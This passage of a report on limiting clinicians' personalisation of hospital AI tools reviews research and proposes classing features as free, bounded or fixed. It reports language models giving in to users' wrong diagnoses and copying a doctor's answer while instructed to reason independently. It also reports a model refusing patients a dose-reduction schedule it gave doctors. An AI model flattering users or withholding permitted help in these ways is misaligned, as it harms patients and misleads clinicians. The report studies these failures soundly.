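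The arguments in these simulations were short and polished, and nobody measured what a doctor would do with the answers. Some of the case reports may also have been in the models' training data, which would make the models better at keeping the correct diagnosis than they would be with new patients.

### Asking the AI first or second

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (npj Digital Medicine, 2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 they had instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. One group saw the model's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, using ordinary resources such as medical reference sites and web searches, then pasted the case and their answers into the model and revised any answers they wanted to change.

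Other doctors marked the answers without knowing who or what wrote them. They marked the list of diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps, so the percentages below are average marks, not the share of correct diagnoses. Doctors averaged 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when they saw the AI second and 85% when they saw it first, while the model alone averaged 87%. The trial was large enough to detect a 10-point difference between the two orders, but not the 3-point difference it found. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, a secondary outcome, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher.

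The model was instructed to finish its own analysis before considering the doctor's, but in the transcripts it did not seem to do so. The researchers had not planned to study this, but they took 29 cases from each group and checked how often the model's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases when the model had seen the doctor's answer and in 3% when it had not. For next steps, the lists overlapped completely in 52% and 24% of cases, respectively.

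This check is small, covers only two of the six written cases, and relied on another language model to judge which items matched. But it fits what Lopez and colleagues later found when they gave GPT-4o the doctors' answers from the trial. The share of GPT-4o's answers that included at least three of the doctor's diagnoses rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

Doctors who consulted the AI second still improved on their own first answers, despite the mirroring. The danger is that they may give too much weight to its agreement. Suppose a doctor's diagnosis is right 70% of the time, and an independent model agrees with her in 80% of the cases where she is right and 10% of those where she is wrong. When it agrees, the chance that she is right rises to 95%. Now suppose the model copies her half of the time. It then agrees in 90% of the cases where she is right and 55% of those where she is wrong, so its agreement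 raises the chance to only 79%. The doctor would see the same agreement on her screen in both cases. In the trial, 97% of doctors who consulted the AI second agreed that its recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses.

Recording the clinician's and the model's judgements before sharing a diagnosis, the safeguard from the radiology paper, would avoid most of this harm. For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's list of diagnoses first. That protection is lost if the tool already has the clinician's opinion from memory or an earlier note.

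### When the belief comes from the patient

Clinicians also type in what patients tell them, and patients ask the same models questions themselves. A patient's belief about which disease she has, unlike her values, can be wrong, and a tool that agrees with a wrong belief does not help her.

In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,391 cases. Each model read a case and ranked five diagnoses. A second model, playing the patient, then insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding any symptoms. The models made the patient's diagnosis their first choice in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was a close alternative to the correct one. For close alternatives, the rate was 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the models then available to free users of two popular chat assistants. When the patient insisted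 on an invented disease, Gemma 3 27B accepted it half the time and Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

Counting only the cases where a model adopts the patient's belief understates the harm. When the simulated patient expressed mild doubt and named no disease, the leading diagnosis still changed in 65.0% of conversations on average. When the patient insisted on a close alternative, accuracy on exam-style cases fell by about 12 points for both Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, because they often moved to a third diagnosis that was neither the patient's nor the correct one. The models ran with extended reasoning switched off, and leaving it on might have made them steadier.

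A claim of medical expertise makes some models easier to sway. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million simulated exchanges on 500 medical questions with five models with public weights, which a hospital can run on its own computers. When a user challenged a correct answer with a false claim, the models gave in 5.1% of the time to users described as laypeople and 9.0% to those described as physicians. Putting the verified answer in the model's instructions reduced the problem but did not remove it. The Brussels hospital whose assistant receives each user's role has reason to test whether that information makes the assistant more deferential.

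A model's answer can also address a false belief and still go along with it. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collected internet forum questions to which verified clinicians had responded by correcting a mistaken assumption instead of answering as asked. In a typical example, a woman with diabetes and a red, injured toe asks how to remove a splinter, when she needs somebody to examine her foot. On 100 such questions, 88% of GPT-5's answers addressed a false assumption, but 73% of all its answers still gave the information the patient had asked for. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 78% and 60%. Even when the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 a list of the false assumptions, 33% of its answers went along with them.

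The patients' questions were real, but the researchers gave them to the models afterwards and nobody acted on the replies. A clinician who asks an assistant to draft a reply to a patient's message could get a draft with the same fault. A hospital that checks only whether the draft contains a warning would miss the fault, because the rest of the draft may tell the patient how to do what it warns against.

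### Harm from what the answer leaves out

The harms described so far come from content that the tool absorbed. A tool that follows its user can also leave things out, and a doctor is unlikely to notice the absence of something she never thought of. The relevant measure is comprehensiveness, the share of decision-relevant information that the output contains.

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured omissions in answers that no user had tailored. They adapted 100 requests for advice that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. Three doctors per case rated possible actions, 4,249 in all, on a scale from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action that belonged in the answer was an error of omission, and recommending one that did not belong was an error of commission. An error counted as severe only if all three raters agreed.

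The researchers tested 20 general models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The advice risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the weakest system was better than no action.

The 80% figure probably overstates how often patients would be harmed. The automatic scoring often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it, and many of the missing items were counselling or follow-up that a doctor might provide without a reminder. The cases came from outpatient care, so the figures may not apply to hospital wards. Still, nearly all the models were worse at including the right actions than at avoiding the wrong ones, and a preference for brevity makes omissions more likely.

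The risk from brevity depends on how well the model chooses what to drop. Suppose a full answer lists 12 actions, two of them critical, and a user's setting leaves room for six. A model that ranks the actions perfectly would keep both critical ones, while a model that drops actions at random would keep both only 23% of the time. Real tools fall between these two, but a tool that ranks actions by what the user usually likes to see could do worse than chance on the ones she tends to overlook. Wu and colleagues did not test saved preferences, so this is an inference from their results.

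Prompting for complete recommendations is not a dependable remedy either. It improved the general models but made the clinical search tools worse, perhaps because the tools' makers had already tuned their instructions. Even when a model gives a complete answer, doctors may not use all of it. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 doctors wrote plans for these cases. Those with access to GPT-5.4 did better than those without AI, but they often left out appropriate actions that the model had suggested.

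A model can also leave out different information depending on who seems to be asking. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) pairs questions about the same clinical problem, one from a patient and one from a doctor. In one pair, somebody who has taken a high dose of the sedative alprazolam for years has ten days of pills left and no psychiatrist for six weeks. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus refused all five times to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, but gave one all five times when a psychiatrist asked. All five models that Gringras could compare left out more for patients than for doctors, by an average of 0.38 points on a harm scale from 0 to 4.

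He wrote the scenarios to provoke withholding. The two versions differed in wording and clinical detail as well as in who was asking, so the gap does not measure the effect of a job title alone. The scoring was also unstable. In 86.6% of answers where one automated scorer found a harmful omission, the other found none. A hospital that counts omissions should expect the total to depend heavily on its scoring rules.

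Together with the results of Ping and colleagues, this suggests that telling a model its user is a doctor can make its answers fuller but also make it defer more when the doctor is wrong. The two studies tested different models on different tasks, so a hospital cannot assume that one effect offsets the other in its own tool.

### From a typed diagnosis to a saved preference

None of these experiments tested a clinician's saved settings. Unlike a diagnosis typed in with one patient's case, a saved preference applies to every patient and usually names no disease. It will probably change any single answer less, but it affects many more answers, including those given before the doctor has formed a view of the patient. The closest evidence on stored information still comes from research on memory profiles outside medicine, where the effect varied widely between models.

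How far the findings apply to a setting depends on what it contains. In the invented hospital's inventory, nine users had a standing instruction that named a favoured drug. Such an instruction is in effect a next step typed in advance, so the results on harmful steps apply directly, and the assistant may recommend the drug to a patient it would hurt. A note template contains no clinical opinion for the assistant to echo, so the evidence on omissions is more relevant to it. A memory of a doctor's past diagnoses could lead to both harmful recommendations and omissions.

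The size of the harm also depends on how often clinicians are wrong, which the simulations fixed in advance. In the trial data that Lopez and colleagues reused, 25 of 92 answers lacked both the correct diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it. Suppose the share on an ordinary ward is 10%. If the assistant always sees the doctor's list, a 5.4-point loss means doctor and tool together miss about five more diagnoses per 1,000 cases than if the tool worked from the case alone. A clinician who sees 1,000 cases a year would hardly notice five more missed diagnoses, but a hospital with 100,000 cases would have 540. With GPT-4o's loss, the increase would be about 30 per 1,000 cases.

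GPT-4o produced many of the worst results, but its figures are not a sound basis for judging a current product. Newer models are not safe by default, since Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna also lost accuracy under pressure from a simulated patient. The kind of question may matter even more than the model. In follow-up challenges, Ping and colleagues found that the odds of sycophancy were about 16 times as high for a question especially likely to cause it as for an average question, and 5.6 times as high for an especially sycophantic model as for an average model. A good score on somebody else's questions is therefore weak evidence of how a tool will behave in a particular clinic, and a hospital needs results for the version it runs, on the kinds of cases its staff see.

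## Weigh the benefit: trust, use and the case against limits

A hospital could prevent some of these errors by switching off every setting, memory and standing instruction in its tools. Clinicians might then use the tools less, a risk that Kostick-Quenet herself acknowledges. People who oppose limits on tailoring cite this risk and also argue that clinicians have information about their patients and wards that the software lacks, and that clinicians should make the clinical decisions.

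### The case for tailoring

For *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* (2025), Cooper, Haroon and colleagues interviewed 20 family doctors, nurses, pharmacists and geriatricians in England about a planned tool for choosing treatments for patients with several long-term conditions. Sixteen said the tool must be simple and work smoothly with the existing record system, or nobody would use it.

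Hospital staff want much the same. For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 intensive and emergency care clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and interviewed 11. In the survey, 91% rated it important that a tool not disrupt their work, and 84% that it align with clinical judgement. One intensive care physician wanted a record system that would learn the physician's habits and show the right information without extra clicks, which is the kind of adaptation Kostick-Quenet warns about. Both studies used invented cases or mock alerts, so they are evidence of what clinicians expect to do rather than what they do in real care.

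An example from Health Education England, formerly the training body for England's health service, illustrates the argument from local knowledge. An AI tool estimates a high risk of prostate cancer from a scan, but the patient takes an unusual drug that may change how his prostate looks. His doctor knows this but the software lacks this information, so she is right to give the estimate less weight. Guidelines have gaps too. Thirteen of the 20 professionals in the English study said that patients with several conditions often need care outside guidelines written for single conditions. An assistant that always put those guidelines first would serve such patients badly.

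Knowing something about one patient is a reason to reject the tool's advice for that patient, but not to change a setting that affects everyone else the doctor treats. Changing the setting requires knowledge that applies across patients, for example that one ward's monitors often give false readings.

Sixteen of the professionals Cooper and colleagues interviewed also insisted that an experienced clinician oversee any decision the tool advised, and one family doctor feared becoming "a servant of an AI". A limit on tailoring leaves the clinician free to reject the advice but restricts her control over what she sees before deciding. She could object that choosing what to read is part of professional judgement, since an experienced doctor skips much of a long summary for good reasons. This is a good argument for letting her adjust layout and length. It is a weaker argument for letting the software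 leave out a test result, because she cannot judge whether to skip a result she never saw.

### How much control people need

The best evidence that people use a model more when they have some control over it comes from forecasting experiments. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict how real high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Participants could use their own forecasts or a statistical model's, and they earned more money for smaller errors. They knew the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The same researchers had earlier found that people often abandon a model after seeing it make mistakes, even when it does better than they do.

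In the first experiment, with 288 people in a university laboratory, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and 76% chose it when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. The second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how far people could move the forecasts.

| Largest change allowed to each forecast | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
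| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

The three groups that could change the model's forecasts did not differ significantly in their willingness to use it, even though one group had 80% less freedom than another. People also did not use all the freedom they had. On average, those who could move a forecast by 10 percentiles moved it by 5, and those who could move it by 2 moved it by 1.3.

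In a third experiment, with 818 people, those who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those who could adjust them freely, and both groups were more satisfied than those who could not adjust them. After learning how large their errors had been, participants chose a method for a second round. Average error in that round was 17.9 percentiles with limited adjustment, 20.3 with free adjustment, 18.2 with the model alone and 24.5 for people who relied on their own forecasts.

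These figures allow a rough comparison of policies, assuming each method's average error stays the same whoever uses it. If the model's forecasts are fixed, 47% of people use them, the rest rely on their own, and the average error is about 21.5 percentiles. If people can adjust the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% use the model and the average error falls to about 19.8. If they can adjust freely, the average error is 20.3 even if everyone uses the model. In this task, limiting adjustments did better than either banning them or allowing them freely.

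For a hospital, the result suggests that a fairly tight limit on changes may reduce use only slightly if clinicians keep some real control, whereas a ban on all changes may reduce it a lot. The result calls for caution, because none of the participants forecast for a living and they knew nothing about the students that the model did not. Dietvorst and colleagues note that large adjustments can improve accuracy when forecasters do have extra information, as doctors often do. They also tested no limit tighter than 2 percentiles or looser than 10, apart from complete freedom.

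The errors also differ in kind. Moving a test-score forecast by two percentiles can add at most two percentiles of error, but raising a sepsis threshold by two points can suppress the only warning a patient's nurse would have had. Participants also saw the original forecast before they adjusted it. A doctor who adjusts a visible risk estimate likewise sees the original, but a doctor whose software has learned to drop a blood test does not.

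### Alerts that clinicians override

Medication alerts provide evidence of how often clinicians dismiss software warnings in real care. The alerts flag problems such as an allergy or a dangerous combination of drugs, and a prescriber who goes ahead anyway overrides the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reported that physicians at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts in 2020.

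An override does not always mean that the prescriber ignored the warning, so rates this high are a weaker case for letting clinicians switch off unwanted alerts than they look. The most common reason for overriding in Medina, at 33%, was that the physician would monitor the patient as the alert recommended, and another 27.1% said they would adjust the dose as recommended. Some of them may have clicked whatever closed the window fastest, but others were probably following the advice while keeping the drug.

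Override rates are also a poor guide to which alerts a hospital can safely remove. In the studies the review covered, clinical experts judged 63.4% to 100% of allergy alert overrides to be appropriate, depending on the study. For alerts about prescribing to older patients, they judged only 14.3% to 57% of overrides to be appropriate. Software that muted the alerts its users dismissed most often would silence many warnings about older patients that users should have heeded.

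*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers drug-interaction alerts from 2009 to 2011 in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, after the health system had already tried to remove unimportant alerts. Prescribers accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts. Of 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, the researchers judged 68.2% appropriate. The other 158 put patients at risk, most often of a sharp fall in blood pressure (28.5%), a dangerous drug reaction called serotonin syndrome (21.5%), or damage to the heart (16.5%). These percentages describe the risks of the drug combinations, not observed injuries.

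The difference between 40% acceptance in the Harvard practices and about 8% in Medina may not be due to the pruning, because the two studies are about a decade apart, in different countries, and one covers outpatients while the other covers inpatients. The Harvard study also had no comparison from before the pruning, so it cannot show how much acceptance rose or whether any of the removed alerts would have prevented harm.

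Such a comparison would have to measure how staff respond to the alerts that remain. Suppose a ward gets 200 medication alerts a week, 20 of them call for a different prescription, and staff act on two of those 20. A pharmacist removes 140 alerts, including four of the important ones by mistake. Pruning helps overall if staff then act on more than two of the 16 important ones left, or one in eight. If they act on 40% of them, about six patients a week benefit instead of two. If their habits don't change, the pruning has only removed four useful warnings. A low override rate alone would not show that staff respond better, because removing unpopular alerts lowers the rate even when nobody pays more attention.

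### Whether trust is the right target

More use helps patients only if clinicians follow the tool when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Researchers call this appropriate reliance. Raising clinicians' trust may increase use, but it can also make them less likely to reject the tool when it is wrong.

Eleven of the 20 professionals in the English interviews would feel comfortable trusting a tool's output if it suggested a familiar course of action. That trust is reasonable when the tool reached its answer independently. But a tool that has learned a clinician's habits will give her familiar advice whether or not it is right, so the familiarity is weak confirmation, as a copied diagnosis would be. Familiar advice is also the least likely to change what she does. Sixteen of the 20 thought an AI tool could educate clinicians, with unexpected output prompting them to learn more. A tool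 adjusted to earn trust through familiarity would give them fewer such prompts.

Doctors' opinion of a model also follows its accuracy only loosely. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 37 physicians scored and ranked language models' and other physicians' analyses of nine written cases. They saw models with better results on standard medical tests as more capable, but further improvements in those results raised their opinion less and less. If the same pattern holds when accuracy falls, a strong model could lose some accuracy through tailoring before its users thought less of it. The study did not test tailoring, so this is only an inference.

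More trust would not be good for everyone, either. Health Education England, drawing on interviews and earlier research, reports that specialists tend to question AI advice, while junior clinicians may accept it uncritically when they have little experience of the condition. It concludes that some specialists will miss the benefits and that less experienced staff may need training to appraise the advice. A friendlier, more agreeable tool might therefore help a sceptical consultant but harm a trainee on the same ward.

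Clinicians' trust also depends on how sick the patient is. In the Emory survey, 75% of clinicians said they would trust AI advice about a stable patient, compared with 47% for a deteriorating patient and 44% for a critically ill one. Whether a hospital should try to close that gap depends on how accurate the tool is for the sickest patients, which an opinion survey cannot measure. If the tool is less accurate for them, the clinicians are right to be wary.

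### Designs people like and designs that help them

The most popular design may not be the best for appropriate reliance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this online with 199 members of the public. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

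Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used a "cognitive forcing" design, which prompts people to think before they accept advice. They had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to get it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people with the immediate designs followed it 64% of the time and chose the right one 8% of the time. People with the forcing designs followed it 48% of the time and chose the right one 27% of the time. People without AI were right on 49% of the same questions, so the forcing designs removed only part of the harm. Across all questions, the two groups with AI were right 56% and 57% of the time. Since people with the forcing designs did better when the AI was wrong, they must have given slightly fewer correct answers when it was right.

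The evidence that people dislike the more useful designs is weaker than the frequent repetition of this claim suggests. When asked whether they would like to use the system often, participants gave the immediate designs 3.78 and the forcing designs 3.62 on a five-point scale, a difference that was not statistically significant. The difference in trust was not significant either, though participants did rate the forcing designs as significantly more complex. The evidence that preference conflicts with performance is mainly correlational, in that people who liked or trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. The design may have caused both, but careless participants may also have found the AI more pleasant to use.

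The forcing designs also helped some people more than others. On the questions the AI got wrong, they raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among people who enjoy it less, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

Newer research with clinicians has had mixed results. In the trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, doctors who had to answer before consulting the AI did no better than those who saw its analysis first, so a forcing design does not always help professionals. Among the Emory clinicians, 10 of 11 preferred a mock alert that let them opt in to a recommendation over one that made them opt out. An opt-in alert resembles the button in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, so a design can require some thought and still be popular.

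Eight of the 11 also preferred an alert that did not mention AI. Several said they were tired of the term, and one worried that seeing it on everything would undermine trust. Hiding the source might make clinicians more willing to accept an alert, but they need to know the source to decide how much to rely on the alert. Darla and colleagues changed several features between each pair of alerts and measured only preferences, so their results do not show which design leads to better decisions, and a hospital that lets users choose their favourite would still have to test this.

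### What patients' trust depends on

It matters to patients that the clinician's trust is well placed, but their own trust depends on different things. For *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash diagnosed with the help of AI. Each person compared six pairs of visits that differed at random in the AI's performance, its training data, who had approved it, and whether a clinician was present.

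| Feature of the visit | Increase in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist, rather than worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI equal to a specialist, rather than worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI equal to a general practitioner, rather than worse than one | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | 18.4 |
| Training data representative of the US population, rather than no information | 11.9 |
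| Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration | 11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known US medical centre | 11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | 7.8 |

The survey did not cover tailoring, but its figures suggest how patients might view the effects. If a clinician's settings reduced a tool's performance from better than a specialist's to no better than a general practitioner's, its appeal would fall by 13.4 points. Certification by the local hospital would offset only 7.8 of those points. Survey respondents were told how well each AI performed, but in practice patients would rarely know that a tool's performance had dropped.

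Patients value a clinician's presence, and they may reasonably assume that the doctor and the software are checking each other. If the tool mostly repeats the doctor's opinion, patients are getting fewer independent checks than they think. Bracic and colleagues measured choices between imaginary visits, so their results don't show how patients would react if they learned this during real treatment.

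### The risk that staff turn to unapproved tools

The most practical objection to strict limits is that clinicians will turn to personal chatbot accounts, which the hospital does not control. Surveys of AI use do not establish how often limits would have this effect. Cooper and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 UK family doctors in which a fifth used generative AI in clinical practice, for tasks that included considering possible diagnoses. At Emory in early 2025, 22 of the 57 clinicians had used AI in their clinical work, 16 of them at least weekly. Neither figure separates approved tools from unapproved ones.

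A limit can do more good than harm even if some clinicians leave the approved tool for personal accounts. Suppose it reduces expected harm by *d* for each clinician who stays and increases it by *e* for each one who switches. If a share *s* switches, the limit is worthwhile when (1 − *s*)*d* > *se*, or *s* < *d* / (*d* + *e*). If *e* is four times *d*, the limit is worthwhile as long as fewer than one in five clinicians switch, which is fewer than 120 of the 600 users in the invented hospital. If *e* is ten times *d*, it stops being worthwhile once about 55 have switched.

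The forecasting experiments suggest that how many clinicians switch will depend more on whether they keep some control than on how much, though participants were not offered a rival tool. A hospital can also make the approved tool more attractive without tailoring its clinical content. Of the 22 Emory clinicians who had used AI, 12 named insufficient training as a barrier, 12 named lack of trust in its recommendations, and seven named disruption to their work. In the interviews, clinicians asked for hands-on help from trained colleagues and for links to the evidence behind a recommendation.

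The hospital can check whether a limit leads staff to stop using its AI tool by surveying them about their use of personal AI accounts before the limit takes effect and again a few months later. The survey should be anonymous, because clinicians who use a forbidden tool have good reason not to admit it.

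## Decide what users may change and how far

A hospital can limit the tailoring of each feature by classifying the features in its inventory as free, bounded or fixed. Users may change free features as they like, but may change bounded features only within limits that the hospital sets. Only the committee responsible for the tool may change fixed features.

### Free, bounded or fixed

The procedure below rests on argument from the evidence about harm and use, not on a trial of its effects.

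1. Ask whose wish the feature carries out. If it is the patient's, take the feature out of the sorting and protect it.
2. Run the feature on a dozen cases next to the untailored version. If the two outputs contain the same information in the same order and recommend the same things, the feature changes only form and is free.
3. If they differ in more than form, grade the worst harm that could plausibly follow from what the feature hides or distorts. The scale that Lopez and colleagues used, from mild harm to death, will do. Whoever grades the harm as severe has to describe a case in which it would happen, or the committee will end up calling everything severe.
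4. Ask whether the user could notice. She could if the screen tells her that the tool has left something out or altered it, and one click brings it back.
5. If the harm could be severe or fatal and the user could not notice, the feature is fixed. If only one of these is true, it is bounded. If neither is, it is free.

The sepsis threshold in the invented hospital's intensive care unit is fixed because a missed case can kill and the nurse sees neither the threshold nor the patient's estimated risk. If the hospital adds the estimate to the unit's patient list, the nurse can see that a patient who has triggered no alert is at 9%, and the threshold becomes bounded. A hospital can also move a feature out of the fixed class by guaranteeing that the most important information always appears, because the worst harm from adapting the rest is then milder.

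Kostick-Quenet suggests expandable menus and buttons that reveal more detail in stages. A record system described in CPSI's *Physician Order Set Favorites FAQ* (2024) works similarly. A doctor who has chosen favourites sees only those in a drop-down list, but can still open everything else by clicking a magnifying-glass icon. She can tell from the icon that other items exist, but not whether today's patient needs one. Where overlooking something could cause serious harm, a message such as "two abnormal results hidden" would be safer.

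### Whether a change of form is harmless

The second step allows changes of form, but some features that look like form are more than that. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work with or without advice from GPT-4 on 20 written cases with scans. The advice came in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. A clinician could ask for any of these in a standing instruction, thinking it only a matter of style.

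| Format | Average length (words) | Cases GPT-4 got right | Radiologists' gain over no AI (points) | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 63 | 75% | 5.0, not significant | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 209 | 65% in first place, 80% anywhere | 2.5, not significant | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 189 | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct. The radiologists rated the formats about equally helpful, so their preferences would not have led them to the one that helped most. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possibilities looks complete and discourages doctors from considering others.

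Part of the difference may come from GPT-4 itself, since asking for another format changed its answers. It put the correct diagnosis first in 13 cases with the list and reached it in 16 with step-by-step reasoning, though a gap of three cases could easily be chance. Among the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, so the advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared. That analysis excludes the cases where format could have mattered most. In another analysis, which kept all the cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage.

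This evidence is enough to put the format of an explanation in the bounded class, where users choose among formats the hospital has tested, but too little to impose one format on everybody, especially as the model is old. Tone needs the same testing, because Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warm made them less accurate. Users can freely change fonts and the spelling of drug names.

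A change in the layout of an order form has contributed to a patient's death. In a case discussed by the physician John McGreevey for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a hospital moved its paper orders onto computers and split up the sheet for potassium and magnesium. The old sheet had reminded doctors to order magnesium along with potassium, and nobody on the project realised that the split had removed this reminder. The hospital investigated and concluded that the change contributed to poor treatment of a patient's low potassium and magnesium, which led to a fatal heart rhythm. The case involved no AI, and the team had not meant to change anybody's treatment.

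### Limits in layers

Others besides the hospital set limits, so it needs a rule for when those limits conflict. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) proposes one for language models in general. In this proposal, law is the top layer and forbids some outputs, such as incitement to genocide. Within the law, each organisation that supplies a model adds its own restrictions, which can differ between suppliers. Users may personalise whatever remains. No lower layer can override a higher one. The first version of the proposal, *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), includes requirements as well as restrictions in the layers. Medicine needs both, because an omission can be the worst error.

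In a hospital the layers would be the law, the vendor, the hospital, the specialty and the user. Suppose the hospital requires every summary to mention a dangerously high potassium result, the cardiology department uses a template with eight headings, and one cardiologist has asked for summaries of 80 words. If a summary can't meet all three requirements, it should exceed the word limit before it departs from the template, and it should always include the potassium result. A language model given all three instructions together may not follow that order, so a separate program has to check the finished summary for the potassium result and add it if it is missing.

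Kirk and colleagues argue that users should control reading level, style and memory because these make a model more useful and create few risks for other people. They do not treat medicine separately. A clinician's settings create risks for her patient, so by the same reasoning she should be free to change fewer settings. She should not control memory, given how much it increased some models' sycophancy in experiments outside medicine.

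### The precedent of personal order sets

Hospitals have already had to decide how much of their software doctors may customize. An order set lets a doctor place a group of orders, such as tests and drugs, for one condition or procedure with a few clicks. A doctor builds a personal order set for her own use.

In *The Characteristics of Personal Order Sets*, Thomas and Davis (2003) concluded that personal order sets were important to the success of computerised ordering at the Queen's Medical Center, a community hospital, but had definite disadvantages. Such sets can make differences between doctors routine, and they are hard to manage centrally. HIMSS CPOE Wiki's *Favorite or Personal Order Sets* adds that in some systems a personal set does not update when the laboratory replaces one test with another.

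A consultant writing in Healthcare Innovation's *The clinical case* describes a hospital with more than 1,500 personal order sets, which contained 270 different scales for matching insulin doses to blood sugar. For the same pain score, 27% of patients received different doses of opioids, and patients received the correct dose of potassium only 56% of the time. He advises hospitals to refuse personal sets and retire any they have. This is one consultant's account, and it gives no figures from after a clean-up. *Hospital undertakes review of preprinted MD orders* reports that a team at another hospital, St. Francis, similarly recommended deleting preprinted orders that belonged to individual doctors, using system-wide ones instead and reviewing them every year.

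Doctors may prefer their department's order sets to ones they build themselves. Lim (2013), in *Physicians' perceptions of and satisfaction with order set types*, surveyed doctors at an 830-bed hospital that offered both personal sets and sets written with each department's specialists. On a seven-point scale, doctors rated the department sets higher than the personal ones for usefulness (5.59 and 4.96) and for how often they used them (5.27 and 4.07). However, only 41 of 186 doctors replied, and some did not know how to build a personal set. Senior doctors were more satisfied with the department sets than junior doctors were (6.33 and 5.23). Lim suggests this was because seniors had done more to develop them, which is a reason to include trainees when a department writes settings for an AI tool.

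The evidence that shared order sets help patients is mixed. A study summarised in AHRQ's *Assessing the Relationship Between Care Processes and Clinical Decision Support* found that using order sets reduced variation in orders and improved outcomes for patients with sepsis. When Asaro, Sheldahl and Char replaced paper order sets with electronic ones in an emergency department, doctors preferred the electronic sets and used them, but compliance with guidelines did not improve.

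The precedent shows that personal settings can multiply until nobody oversees them, but it is weaker evidence that withdrawing them makes patients healthier. The case for limits is stronger for AI in one respect, because a doctor can read every item in an order set before she signs it but never sees what an assistant leaves out of an answer because of a saved preference.

### Kinds of limit

Required content is the most direct protection against omissions. The hospital lists the findings, diagnoses and warnings that the tool must show regardless of the user's preferences, and a program checks each output for them. Hospitals have similarly added prompts to ordering software after accidents. *The pitfalls of electronic health orders* describes a pop-up, added after a preventable death, that appeared when somebody ordered continuous bladder irrigation. It recommended consulting a urologist and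 gave the pager number.

If every accident adds an item, the list will grow until clinicians ignore it, as they already ignore many medication alerts. A committee could cap the list at 20 items and remove one whenever it adds another. The list also covers only what its writers anticipated, so it does little for the unexpected findings that Kostick-Quenet considers most valuable.

A permitted range suits numeric settings, such as an alert threshold or a muting period. It leaves each unit some control, and Dietvorst and colleagues found in forecasting experiments that even a little control made people much more willing to use a model. But the hospital needs data to choose the range's limits, and a range that is safe on one ward may be unsafe on another with sicker patients.

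Expiry dates deal with preferences that users have forgotten. Guidelines from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US safety organisation, say order sets should be reapproved at least every two years, according to HealthExec's *ISMP releases Guidelines for Standard Order Sets*. In a survey reported in Provation Medical's *Order Sets The DIY Dilemma* (2018), nearly one in five hospital executives said they had no defined policy on how often to update order sets. Provation sells order sets, so it has an interest in this finding.

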